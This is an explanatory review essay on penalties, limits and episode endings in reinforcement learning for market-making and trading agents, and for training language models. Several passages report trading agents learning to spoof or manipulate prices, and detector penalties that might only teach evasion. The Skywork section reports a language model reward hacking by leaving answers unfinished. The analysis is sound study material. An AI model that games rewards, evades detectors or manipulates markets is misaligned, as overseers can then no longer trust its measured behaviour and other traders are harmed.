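A market maker continuously offers to buy a security at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a slightly higher price, the ask. It earns the difference, called the spread, but the securities it has bought may lose value before it can sell them.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) trained a simulated market maker for 400 episodes of up to 200 steps. An episode ended early if the agent ran out of cash or sold more shares than it held. They trained one version only to maximise profit. The other was also penalised for every dollar of cash below a minimum and for the value of any inventory above a maximum. They judged both on profit alone.

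The version without penalties repeatedly earned zero. Nand and Guney suggest it had learned to set prices at which hardly anyone would trade. The penalised version earned far more in total and generally kept a narrower spread. Its episodes ended early at first but became longer as it learned.

The unpenalised agent's inactivity was probably a failure of learning. Nand and Guney suggest that it may have found most trades unprofitable, but the penalised agent earned more in the same simulator, so profitable policies existed. The simulated customers also have no inside knowledge to use against the market maker, because their prices vary at random around the last market price. Early trades may have lost money or ended the episode, which would make a wide spread look attractive before the agent had found anything better. Why the penalties helped is less clear, but the inventory penalty may have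 pushed the agent to sell, and so to offer prices that customers would accept.

The evidence for any such explanation is weak. Nand and Guney report no repeated training runs or error bars, and they don't give the cash and inventory levels that triggered the penalties. If they trained each version only once, a different random seed might have made the penalised agent the inactive one.

### How an inventory charge can stop trading

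In other work on market making, researchers suspect the penalty itself of causing inactivity. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, a master's thesis, traces one influential reward to work by Thomas Spooner and co-authors in 2018. Leaving out a constant that scales the inventory terms, it is

r = spread earned + Φ − max(0, ηΦ)

Here Φ is the change in the value of the agent's inventory. With η = 0.5, the agent's reward includes half of any gain on its inventory but all of any loss, so the agent has more reason to earn money from the spread than from bets on the price. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 cent, the formula penalizes the agent by an average of 0.25 cents per step for holding one share.

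Later designs often make this charge explicit. *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market* (2025) subtracts an amount proportional to the square of the inventory at every step. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a charge proportional to the inventory itself, and reports that the charge reduces both the average profit and its variability.

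If the inventory penalty is large enough, the best policy is not to trade at all. Suppose a market maker earns 2 cents by buying a share and selling it 30 steps later, and the penalty per step is 0.1 cents times the square of its inventory. The penalty for holding one share comes to 3 cents, so a profitable trade lowers the agent's return by 1 cent. Ten shares would earn 20 cents but incur 300 cents in penalties. The agent is right not to trade if the 0.1 reflects how much the designer dislikes the risk, but its inactivity is an artefact if the designer just picked a convenient round number.

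Lejmi started from JaxMARL-HFT, a market simulator that Mohl and co-authors published in 2025. In three training runs, their market maker chose not to quote any prices for between 61.1 and 97.7 per cent of the time, which they attributed partly to the inventory penalty. In a preliminary experiment, Lejmi removed the option of not quoting, but the reward still favoured not trading. The agent switched mostly to the widest quotes it could still choose, several price steps outside a market whose own spread was only two steps, and nobody traded with it.

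### When staying out of the market is the right answer

Even without an inventory charge, an agent can also learn to stay out of the market. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading, from Scratch*, from the trading blog quantjourney, trained a simple agent that could buy, sell short or stay out. The agent observed its position and how far the price was from its recent average, and its reward was its profit after costs. The prices were artificial and tended to return to their average, and each change of position cost 0.01 per cent. The agent gained 32.5 per cent on unseen data and was in the market only 23 per cent of the time.

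In the blog's next experiment, ten agents trained on 15-minute Bitcoin prices with different random seeds and a trading cost of 0.02 per cent. In a test on seven weeks of unseen prices up to July 2026, nine agents never traded and the tenth lost 5.7 per cent. All ten did better than buying and holding Bitcoin, which lost 10.6 per cent, but nine did so only by staying out of a falling market, which takes no skill.

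According to the blog, staying out was rational because the agents had found no strategy whose gains could cover its trading costs. The tenth agent's results support this. It made 680 trades and was in the market 6.9 per cent of the time, which fits about 340 positions held for one 15-minute interval each. Opening and closing them would have cost about 13.6 per cent of the account, so without costs the agent would have gained roughly 8 per cent. One agent's results over seven weeks could be luck, but they are what one would expect if the price pattern was real but too small to trade profitably.

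Nine inactive agents don't prove that there were no profitable trades to find, though. Each could distinguish only 27 situations, and learning by trial and error is biased towards inactivity. An agent that overestimates a trade keeps making it and soon corrects its estimate, but one that underestimates a trade stops making it, except for occasional random attempts, and may never discover the error. Staying out always earns exactly zero, so bad luck can't make it look worse than it is. The test on artificial prices is useful because it shows that the same program can learn to trade when the gains are large enough. The blog also predicts that the Bitcoin agents will trade thousands of times if the cost is set to zero, but gives no results for that case.

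Some market makers aren't allowed to stay out of the market for long. According to Lejmi, the London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote prices during at least 90 per cent of continuous trading. Deutsche Börse requires an average of 50 per cent of daily trading hours. An inactive agent would be useless to a firm with such an obligation, even if inactivity earned the most.

### Taking inventory limits out of the reward

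Lejmi argues that any charge for holding inventory makes an empty position look safest, so he controls inventory through the simulator's rules. One rule sets a hard cap on the number of units the agent can hold. The other is a loss stop, which allows the agent only to close existing positions once its losses in an episode pass a threshold. The threshold starts loose and tightens during training, so that the agent can learn from trading before the rule becomes strict.

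With this loss stop, the agent still bears the full losses on its inventory and the cost of closing it, so the stop doesn't create the incentive to gamble that bankruptcy does. The stop takes away only the chance to earn more from the spread.

Lejmi trained and tested the agents on data from 417 five-minute markets on Polymarket, an exchange where contracts pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The redesigned market maker quoted prices more often than the JaxMARL-HFT version retrained on the same data, and lost less in unseen markets. But it had more information about the market and a wider choice of quotes, so the effect of the cap and the loss stop is unknown. Lejmi trained each design only once and found no design that reliably made a profit on average.

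The thesis also tests splitting the work between two agents. A quoter sets the prices and earns the spread. A risk manager gains or loses as the inventory changes in value, and pays to close positions. The quoter therefore has a reason to accept bad trades, since the risk manager takes the losses. Suppose the quoter buys one unit 1 tick (the smallest price step) below the mid-price, which is halfway between the best bid and the best ask. If the mid-price then falls by 3 ticks, the quoter has earned 1 tick and the risk manager has lost 3.

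To prevent this, Lejmi mixes each agent's own reward with half of their combined result, which is −2 in the example. If the shared part has a weight of λ, the quoter receives

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

so the trade lowers its reward once λ is above 0.5. Another term charges the quoter directly when the price moves against it after a trade. Dividing the work did badly without these changes to the reward and much better with them.

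### Halting trade when the market is turbulent

A safety rule can also override the agent in response to the market. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, describe a strategy from 2020 that sells all its shares when a turbulence index passes a threshold. It buys nothing until the index falls below the threshold again. The index is

turbulence = (y − μ) Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)ᵀ

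where y lists the stocks' current returns and μ their historical averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each stock usually varies and how closely the stocks move together.

For a single stock, the index is the square of the number of standard deviations between the return and its average. If the average is zero and the standard deviation is 1 per cent, a fall of 3 per cent gives an index of 9. For two such stocks with a correlation of 0.9, a fall of 2 per cent in both gives an index of about 4. If one falls by 2 per cent while the other rises by 2 per cent, the index is 80, because stocks that normally move together rarely diverge so much.

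Yang and colleagues justify selling when the index is high by arguing that prices will fall. But a rise of 3 per cent also gives an index of 9, so a high index can mean either a crash or a sharp recovery. The index rises only after prices have moved, so the strategy takes the first loss in full, and it may miss the recovery if turbulence stays high. The simulator assumes that the agent can sell everything at the closing price without affecting that price, which is least realistic in a panic.

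The strategy used three agents, trained with the algorithms PPO, A2C and DDPG. Every three months, it selected the agent with the best Sharpe ratio over the previous three months to trade next. The test covered 30 large US stocks from January 2016 to May 2020, with a trading cost of 0.1 per cent.

| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recent agent | 70.4% | 1.30 | 9.7% |
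| PPO only | 83.0% | 1.10 | 23.7% |
| A2C only | 60.0% | 1.12 | 10.2% |
| DDPG only | 54.8% | 0.87 | 14.8% |
| Dow Jones index | 38.6% | 0.47 | 37.1% |

A mixture of the Dow Jones index and cash with a maximum drawdown of 9.7 per cent would have gained only about 10 per cent, so holding less stock can't by itself explain the strategy's performance. But Yang and colleagues didn't run the strategy without the halt, so their results don't show how much the halt contributed. The A2C agent was in control during the crash of early 2020. When each agent traded alone for the whole period, A2C also had a small drawdown, while PPO had a much larger one, apparently with the same halt. The choice of agent may therefore have mattered as much as the halt.

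A halt that is active during training also affects the policy. The agent never holds shares through a long period of high turbulence, so it can't learn what to do if the index misses a crisis. The halt may also make large positions more attractive in calm markets, because it limits some of the losses those positions would otherwise cause.

### Charging for unsold stock at the end

Market makers often want to finish the day with little inventory. If a simulator values leftover shares at the mid-price, it leaves out the price drop that selling a large holding would cause, and the agent has no reason to sell them.

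At the end of an episode in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the simulator sells any inventory above a limit at the prices buyers are offering, and values the rest at the mid-price. Suppose the limit is 400 shares, and the agent ends with 1,000 shares when the mid-price is 10 dollars. If buyers want 300 shares at 9.99 dollars, 300 at 9.98 and 400 at 9.95, the agent loses 9 dollars, relative to the mid-price, on the 600 shares it has to sell. Selling all 1,000 would lose 29 dollars. Apart from the running penalty, the agent has no reason to reduce its holding below 400.

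*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) values inventory throughout the episode at prices at which the agent could close its position. It also subtracts a running penalty for inventory, which it replaces at the last step with a penalty proportional to the square of the remaining inventory. If that final penalty is 0.01 times the square, it is 1 point for 10 unsold shares and 100 points for 100, so the agent has a strong reason to sell most of a large holding but little reason to sell the last few shares.

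An inventory penalty applied only at the end of an episode is less likely to make an agent stop trading than one applied at every step. If the agent buys 10 shares at step 50 of a 200-step episode and sells them at step 80, a penalty of 0.01 times the square of its inventory subtracts 30 points from its reward when applied at every step and nothing when applied only at the end. But the final penalty alone also lets the agent hold a dangerously large position during the episode, as long as it can sell before the end.

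As with other deadlines, the agent needs to observe how much time is left. Otherwise, it has to keep its inventory low throughout the episode to avoid ending with unsold shares. If the firm will carry the shares over to the next day, the end of the day is only a truncation, and a final charge on them would make the agent sell unnecessarily.

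## Do profit-seeking agents learn to manipulate markets, and can penalties stop them?

Loss limits and position limits restrict how much a trading agent can lose or hold, but they do little to stop it from making money by misleading other traders or manipulating the price. In simulated markets, agents rewarded only for profit have learned to do both. Penalties have reduced this behaviour, but it is less clear that they have stopped it.

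A trade's price impact is the change in price it causes. Buying tends to push the price up and selling to push it down. In a pump-and-dump, a trader raises the price, for example by buying heavily, and then sells at the higher price. US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

Suppose an agent owns 100 shares and the highest offer from a buyer is $10.00 per share. The agent places orders to buy 2,500 shares at $9.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their offers to $10.05. The agent then sells its 100 shares and cancels its buy orders, making $5 more than it would have by selling at $10.00.

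Loss limits and position limits would not prevent this, because the agent made a profit and never held more than 100 shares. Honest traders also place and cancel orders all day, so those actions alone do not identify spoofing. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) argues that the usual safety methods work for harm that a program can measure immediately, such as a bankrupt account, but work badly when the harm is hard to define, comes from a sequence of acceptable actions and has nothing to do with the agent's main task. According to Byrd, the US regulator's guidance excludes reckless trading from spoofing, so an agent that learns to spoof without anyone intending it may not break the rule.

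### How buying slowly and selling fast can pay

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market where an agent can profit purely from its own price impact. At each of 21 steps it trades an amount v, which is positive for buying and negative for selling. The market price S then changes to

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + random noise

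and the agent trades at the price Sₜ₋₁ + κv. The θ term is a lasting impact, while κ is an extra cost that affects only the current trade. The agent starts with no inventory and must end with none, so it can't profit just by holding an asset whose price happens to rise.

The exponent δ makes manipulation possible. In the study it is 0.1, so a trade six times as large moves the price only about 1.2 times as far. With the study's other settings (θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003), the best plan that uses only two trading speeds is to buy about 0.18 units at each of the first 18 steps and sell about 1.1 units at each of the last three. If each purchase raises the price by 1 point, the 18 purchases raise it by 18 points and the three sales lower it by only 3.6. The agent therefore sells near the top, for an expected profit of about 0.001 after the extra costs. The reverse plan, selling borrowed units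 slowly and buying them back fast, has the same expected profit.

If δ were 1, a sale six times as large would move the price six times as far, and every round trip would lose money on average at these costs.

The position in the plan above peaks at about 3.3 units. A position limit of 1 unit cuts that peak by 70 per cent but leaves about half the profit, because small trades have a large impact for their size.

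### Results at three levels of volatility

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent on 500 episodes with DDPG, a standard algorithm for actions of any size. The agent saw only its inventory, the time and the price. They compared it with traders who knew the form of the price model but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from 500 or 5,000 past orders, and with traders who knew the exact values. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths over 1,000 test episodes. An asterisk marks profits significantly above zero at the 5 per cent level. The rows for estimated values are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, so they have no asterisks.

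| Trader | High volatility | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Exact values, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Values estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Values estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 11 | 5* | 5* |

At medium volatility, the agent earned more than the trader with ten times as much data. At low volatility, that trader could estimate the market accurately and earned more than the agent. At high volatility, neither the agent nor the traders with exact values made a profit that the test could distinguish from luck.

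Random price movements average out, so a fixed plan has the same expected profit at every level of volatility. This casts doubt on Tsaknaki and colleagues' conclusion that high volatility prevents traders from exploiting the manipulation. At high volatility, the agent's average profit of 11 has a standard error of about 14, and detecting a true profit of 5 would take roughly 30,000 test episodes instead of 1,000. A patient trader would therefore still have a reason to manipulate a volatile market, though the plan would be harder for an agent to learn and for a regulator to spot.

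### Did the agent discover the manipulation?

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. This pattern looks like a pump-and-dump, but two features of the set-up may explain much of it.

As printed in the paper, the reward for each step is Sv − κv², so the agent gains from buying instead of being charged for it. Tsaknaki and colleagues say that the agent's preference for buying is consistent with this formula. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first. The agent must also end with no inventory, a rule that a designer might add for safety. This rule forces the opposite trade on the last step, which is the "dump".

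By the study's formula, twenty equal purchases followed by one sale can earn at most about 0.0005 on average, which is what the agent earned at low and medium volatility. The agent may therefore have learned only to keep trading in one direction in suitably small amounts. Training the same agent in a market with δ = 1, where buying for 20 steps loses money, would help settle this. If it still bought for 20 steps, the pattern would come from the reward and the ending rule. The paper reports no such test. It gives better evidence that a learning agent can end up with a profitable manipulative strategy than that the agent learned the strategy from its own price impact.

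### How large a fine would have to be

The obvious remedy is to make manipulation unprofitable. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) calculates the effect of fines in a small model where a trader moves across a grid towards a target for portfolio growth. A blocked square represents a lack of willing trading partners. The trader can act honestly or spoof, and spoofing moves the block.

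When spoofing and honest actions each cost 1 point, spoofing was among the best actions in most positions. From one of these, spoofing reached the target in two steps, while honest trading took four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of spoofing to as much as 4.53 points, only honest actions were optimal. Making spoofing less reliable was less effective. Even when it moved the block only one time in ten, it was still among the best actions in several positions.

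This agrees with the earlier results on penalties, since a large enough finite penalty removes the behaviour. But in this model every action is already labelled as honest or dishonest. In a real market someone has to recognise the spoofing first, and the fine has to make up for the cases they miss. If a regulator catches one case in ten, the fine has to be ten times what would be just enough with perfect detection.

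### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd placed his agents, which had no action labelled "spoof", in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made offers at random around a private valuation, and 500 compared the market price with their own valuation. The remaining ten were fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book, the list of unfilled offers. These ten are natural targets for a spoofer because they react to orders that nobody has accepted yet.

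Byrd wrote a program by hand to generate examples of spoofing. It bought shares, placed buy orders just below the best current offer, waited for others to raise the price, sold its shares and cancelled the orders. He divided every trader's activity into blocks of 20 actions, which gave 2.6 million blocks, about 3 per cent of them from the spoofer. He then trained a neural network to score each block from 0 to 1 by how much it resembled spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or to sell. It made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 blocks that were not used in training.

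Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with agents that used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. Their reward was the profit or loss whenever they sold their shares, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. All of them had a position limit, a cap on the number of shares they could hold. The unconstrained agent could buy immediately, place a resting order (one that waits in the order book) slightly below the market price, cancel or refresh its orders, sell, or do nothing. A restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing.

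| Agent | Average profit ($) | Detector score | Average profit of order-book traders ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Shaped reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Re-ranked actions | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

The unconstrained agent's profit in the table is for resting orders of 2,500 shares, while its score is an average over six order sizes. With orders of 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when someone accepted one of its misleading orders.

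Byrd concludes that the agent inadvertently learned to spoof. The high score and the losses of the order-book traders both support this. But he had chosen the actions so that spoofing was possible, and had checked with a hand-written policy that it was profitable. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to spoof when spoofing is easy to find, but gives weaker evidence of how often this would happen with a wider choice of actions.

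### Using a detector to reduce the reward

To discourage spoofing, Byrd multiplied the reward for closing a profitable position by a factor that depends on the detector's score Θ for the agent's last 20 actions:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of 1,000 dollars then counts as 245 if the score is 0.755 and as 928 if it is 0.072. Byrd calls this reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which policy is best.

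The factor only reduces the reward for spoofing, so spoofing is still worthwhile if it is profitable enough. Applying the average score to the average profit gives rough estimates. Spoofing with orders of 2,500 shares would be worth about 15,100 after the reduction, less than the roughly 18,500 from the shaped agent's new behaviour. With orders of 1,500 shares, spoofing would still be worth about 29,600. The real figures may differ, because the score may be higher than average when the agent sells. If the only alternative were the restricted agent's 405 dollars, the detector would have to give a score above 0.993 to make an income of 61,764 unattractive.

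Byrd's other method, re-ranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses its actions. Before each choice, the detector scores what the agent's recent history would look like with each possible action added. The probability of choosing action a is then proportional to

exp(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a)))

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. If two actions both have a value of 2 and the detector gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0, the agent chooses the suspicious one about 14 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

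Like methods that scale down future reward after a violation, this formula works only if the values are positive. If both actions have a value of −2, the formula raises the suspicious one to −0.2, and the agent chooses it about 86 per cent of the time. That may not have mattered in Byrd's market, where trading was usually profitable, but in a harder market the formula could encourage the suspicious behaviour. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid the problem.

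### Did the agent stop spoofing?

Both methods reduced the detector's score by about 90% or more, and Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But the study used the same detector to change the agents' behaviour and to measure the result, so a low score could mean that an agent had stopped spoofing or that it had learned a form of spoofing the detector didn't detect. The same uncertainty applies when language models are penalised for detected cheating.

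The detector was trained on variations of one hand-written spoofer, and its inputs don't include the size or price of an order. Its accuracy on new blocks from the same program is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different kind of spoofer. It did recognise the unconstrained agent, which nobody had programmed to spoof, so it can generalise to some extent. But that agent had not been trained to avoid detection, whereas the shaped agent received more reward whenever the detector's score for it fell. Byrd cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by making its orders look like market making.

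The profits are another reason to doubt that the shaped agent stopped spoofing. It earned about 49 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders lost about 48 times as much as they did with the restricted agent in the market. Some of the difference may come from legitimate use of resting orders, which the restricted agent couldn't place. But the same traders were the unconstrained agent's main source of profit, and Byrd doesn't show how the shaped agent made its money. The traders' losses were almost 90 per cent lower than with the unconstrained agent, so the penalty reduced the harm even if it didn't end the spoofing.

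Byrd acknowledges that his methods can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together. Keeping one out of training and using it only for the final measurement would make the test fairer. Only the restricted agent was unable to spoof, because it couldn't place an order and then withdraw it. But the same restriction would make a market maker useless, because market makers have to keep updating their quotes.

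### Agents that learn not to compete

Agents can also harm a market together without misleading anyone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied traders who know what an asset is really worth. Suppose there are two such traders, the asset is worth 12 dollars more than its usual price, and each unit either one buys raises the price by 1 dollar.

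| Units bought | Price increase | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

If each trader does the best it can given what the other does, both buy 4 units. They would both earn more by buying 3, but then either could gain by buying more. Human traders might collude by agreeing to hold back. Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to hold back without communicating.

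They did, in two ways. When there was little random trading by others and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, the agents learned to use the last price as a signal. Both agents traded cautiously after moderate price movements, but after a large one they traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered their profits. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more for one period, both agents traded aggressively in the next. The agents' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, and this extra profit was about three quarters of what perfect cooperation would have brought. It disappeared when the agents could no longer see the last price.

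In other markets, the agents traded cautiously because of a learning error, which may also have kept some of the Bitcoin agents described earlier from trading. An agent seldom repeats an action that has gone badly, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. Aggressive trades are the most exposed to other people's random orders, so all the agents become too cautious, which raises their joint profits. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more, the other didn't react, so the agents' caution didn't depend on a threat of punishment.

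The agents' strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle in each simulation. At one decision per second during US trading hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues point out that firms train their agents in simulators, which can run through many periods quickly. But rival firms don't normally train their agents together, so it is unclear whether agents trained separately would learn to respond to each other in this way.

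### Is this collusion, and what could a penalty do?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a reply published by Bloomberg Law, Brown (2025) objects that the word "collusion" implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, when Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues concede part of this point, saying that the learning error may not count as collusion under the terminology of earlier work on pricing algorithms, but they argue that its effects on the market are much the same. Brown's objection bears on whether anyone is to blame, but it doesn't affect the finding that prices in the simulations became less informative and trading became more costly for others.

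*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the broader concern that agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. A market can work well even if individual traders make mistakes, provided those mistakes are independent and so cancel out.

The tools described in the previous sections could make this problem worse. In the two-trader example, a position limit of 3 units would produce the same outcome as perfect cooperation, and a penalty on risk would also push both agents towards smaller trades. A designer who adds either one to make an agent safer may also make the market less competitive.

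A penalty for the behaviour itself would require a detectable sign of it. Agents that react to the last price show one by trading aggressively after large price movements. Hiding the last price removed the effect in the simulations, but a firm has little reason to hide it from its own agent if doing so lowers its profits. Agents that hold back because of a learning error just look cautious. But a firm that corrected this error in its own agent could earn more, as the trader who buys 4.5 units does, and the other agents wouldn't punish it. Competition between firms might therefore reduce this kind of restraint without a penalty.

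## What happens when the same tools are used to train language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The simplest episode is one answer to one question. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 if a program confirms the answer to a maths problem and 0 or −1 if it doesn't.

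An episode can also be a long run of tool use. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands for up to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and receives a reward if its finished code passes a set of tests.

Developers use episode endings, penalties and extra reward to train language models much as they do to train robots and trading agents. They also penalize a language model for drifting away from the original model and for detected cheating.

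### Answers that run out of tokens

Some answers reach the token limit before the model has given a result. This is usually a truncation, because the model could have gone on writing, and an algorithm with value estimates could bootstrap there. But many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value estimates. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

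A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The simplest way to handle a cut-off answer is to score it as a failure.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes the opposite error. Weaker models sometimes reach the correct answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit, and a program that only checks the answer still gives these responses a reward of 1.

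*DAPO* tests two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off answers out of the training update. The soft penalty instead adds a term that depends on the answer's length L:

- 0, if L is at most 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if the answer goes over 20,480

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 after the length penalty. At the length limit it would earn 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

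On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. Filtering raised the score to 36, another change to 38, and the soft penalty to 41. The complete method reached 50. The team added the changes one after another, so each might have contributed a different amount in another order.

### What filtering stops rewarding

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) uses an identity to explain the risk of filtering out cut-off answers. When these answers count as failures, overall accuracy is the share of answers the model finishes times its accuracy on those answers. A model that finishes 90 per cent of its answers and gets 60 per cent of the finished ones right has an overall accuracy of 54 per cent. One that finishes 40 per cent and gets 80 per cent of those right has an overall accuracy of 32 per cent, but looks better if training ignores the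 unfinished answers.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains four correct, two wrong and two cut off, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the rest. The advantages depend on how the developer treats the last two:

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each cut-off answer | Sum over finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
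| Left out of the update, counted in the group mean | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Left out of both | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |

With the last treatment, the advantages of the finished answers cancel out, so training gives the model no overall push towards finishing.

*Skywork* compared the three treatments at a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With cut-off answers left out of both calculations, accuracy on finished answers rose, but the model hit the limit more and more often and its overall accuracy fell, which the paper describes as apparently a form of reward hacking. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update alone gave results in between. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where few answers are cut off, all three models were equally accurate, so filtering had brought no lasting benefit.

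Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same problem in PPO, which compares each answer's reward with a prediction V from a second network, the critic. Let C be the event that the model finishes its answer. If the model learns only from finished answers, its average update follows

∇E[R | C] + (E[R | C] − V) ∇log P(C)

where ∇ is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. The term on the left improves the reward of finished answers, and the one on the right makes finishing more likely. If the critic also trains only on finished answers, V approaches E[R | C] and the push towards finishing disappears. If it trains on all answers, V approaches the overall average. That average is lower as long as cut-off answers do worse, so the push remains.

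In the experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters trained on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When both networks ignored cut-off answers, the reward for finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100 per cent. When neither network ignored them, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Ignoring them only in the model's own updates worked best of the three, though the share of cut-off answers still jumped once, near step 160.

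Zhou and colleagues then added two changes to steady the critic. Across programming, mathematics and search tasks, the best scores were 2 to 15 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of ordinary PPO. The main comparison shows only one training run per method and task.

### Why studies of filtering disagree

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering out truncated answers helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens and hurt at 32,000. This is likely because a short limit cuts off many answers that were going well, so scoring them as failures adds mostly noise. An answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to be rambling.

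*rStar2-Agent* (2025) found that filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong answers. It suggests that many of these answers were repetitive, and that the model couldn't learn to stop repeating itself without a negative reward.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) therefore filters out a cut-off answer only if the answer isn't known to be wrong and doesn't repeat itself. For models trained to write code, this gave better final results than filtering out all cut-off answers or none.

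In *VL Norm* (2025), neither of *DAPO*'s remedies helped on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers and the soft penalty the shortest, which seems to have limited exploration. But the soft penalty applied to the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. If the limit was 3,072, as in *VL Norm*'s standard setting, the penalty began after only a third of the allowed length, compared with 80 per cent in *DAPO*. The result may therefore reflect the penalty's settings more than a weakness of soft penalties in general.

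The length of the limit doesn't fully explain the different findings, since *AceReason-Nemotron* and *Skywork* reached opposite conclusions at about 8,000 tokens. They used different models and training data, and *Skywork* judged the methods partly by tests at a much longer limit.

### When a long run should end

Liu and colleagues train models on long runs of tool use and give no reward if the model uses up its turns or tokens. They also end the run immediately if the model repeats a tool call or writes one in an invalid format. Many training programs instead give the model a hint after a malformed call and let it continue. If the run then succeeds, the reward also reinforces the malformed call, so the model learns to make such calls more often.

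To test training methods, researchers repeatedly trained a small model on the same 160 software tasks. With a public training program that didn't penalise malformed calls, the success rate reached about 70 per cent and collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. With the stricter rules, it levelled off at 74.5 per cent and began to collapse on the 42nd pass. Another format check and several corrections to the training system eventually brought it to 95.8 per cent. The episode endings clearly weren't the only cause of the instability, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the token limit from that of the format rules.

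*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) instead discards runs of extreme length, on the grounds that a negative reward for every step would distort learning. A run of 80 turns, for example, may contain 70 sensible ones. But the analysis of filtering suggests that discarding such runs can remove the model's incentive to finish in time.

A model might avoid some of this waste if it could tell when a task was hopeless. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models at each turn of a recorded run whether they could still succeed and how much of their budget they would need. The models were usually too optimistic. On failed runs, they mostly still predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget and recognised the failure only in the last 20 per cent.

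Even so, ending a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs. The success rate dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded.

### Penalties for length

Scoring cut-off answers as failures already penalizes length. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule on purpose, with a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and no longer than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. It cites earlier evidence that, with a suitable learning algorithm, this simple reward can match the best methods at balancing accuracy against length.

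In *Skywork*, training at the 8,000-token limit with cut-off answers scored as failures shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to about 5,400. Accuracy at a limit of 32,000 tokens stayed about the same. When the team later raised the training limit, both length and accuracy increased, so training under the shorter limit hadn't stopped the model from learning to use longer reasoning.

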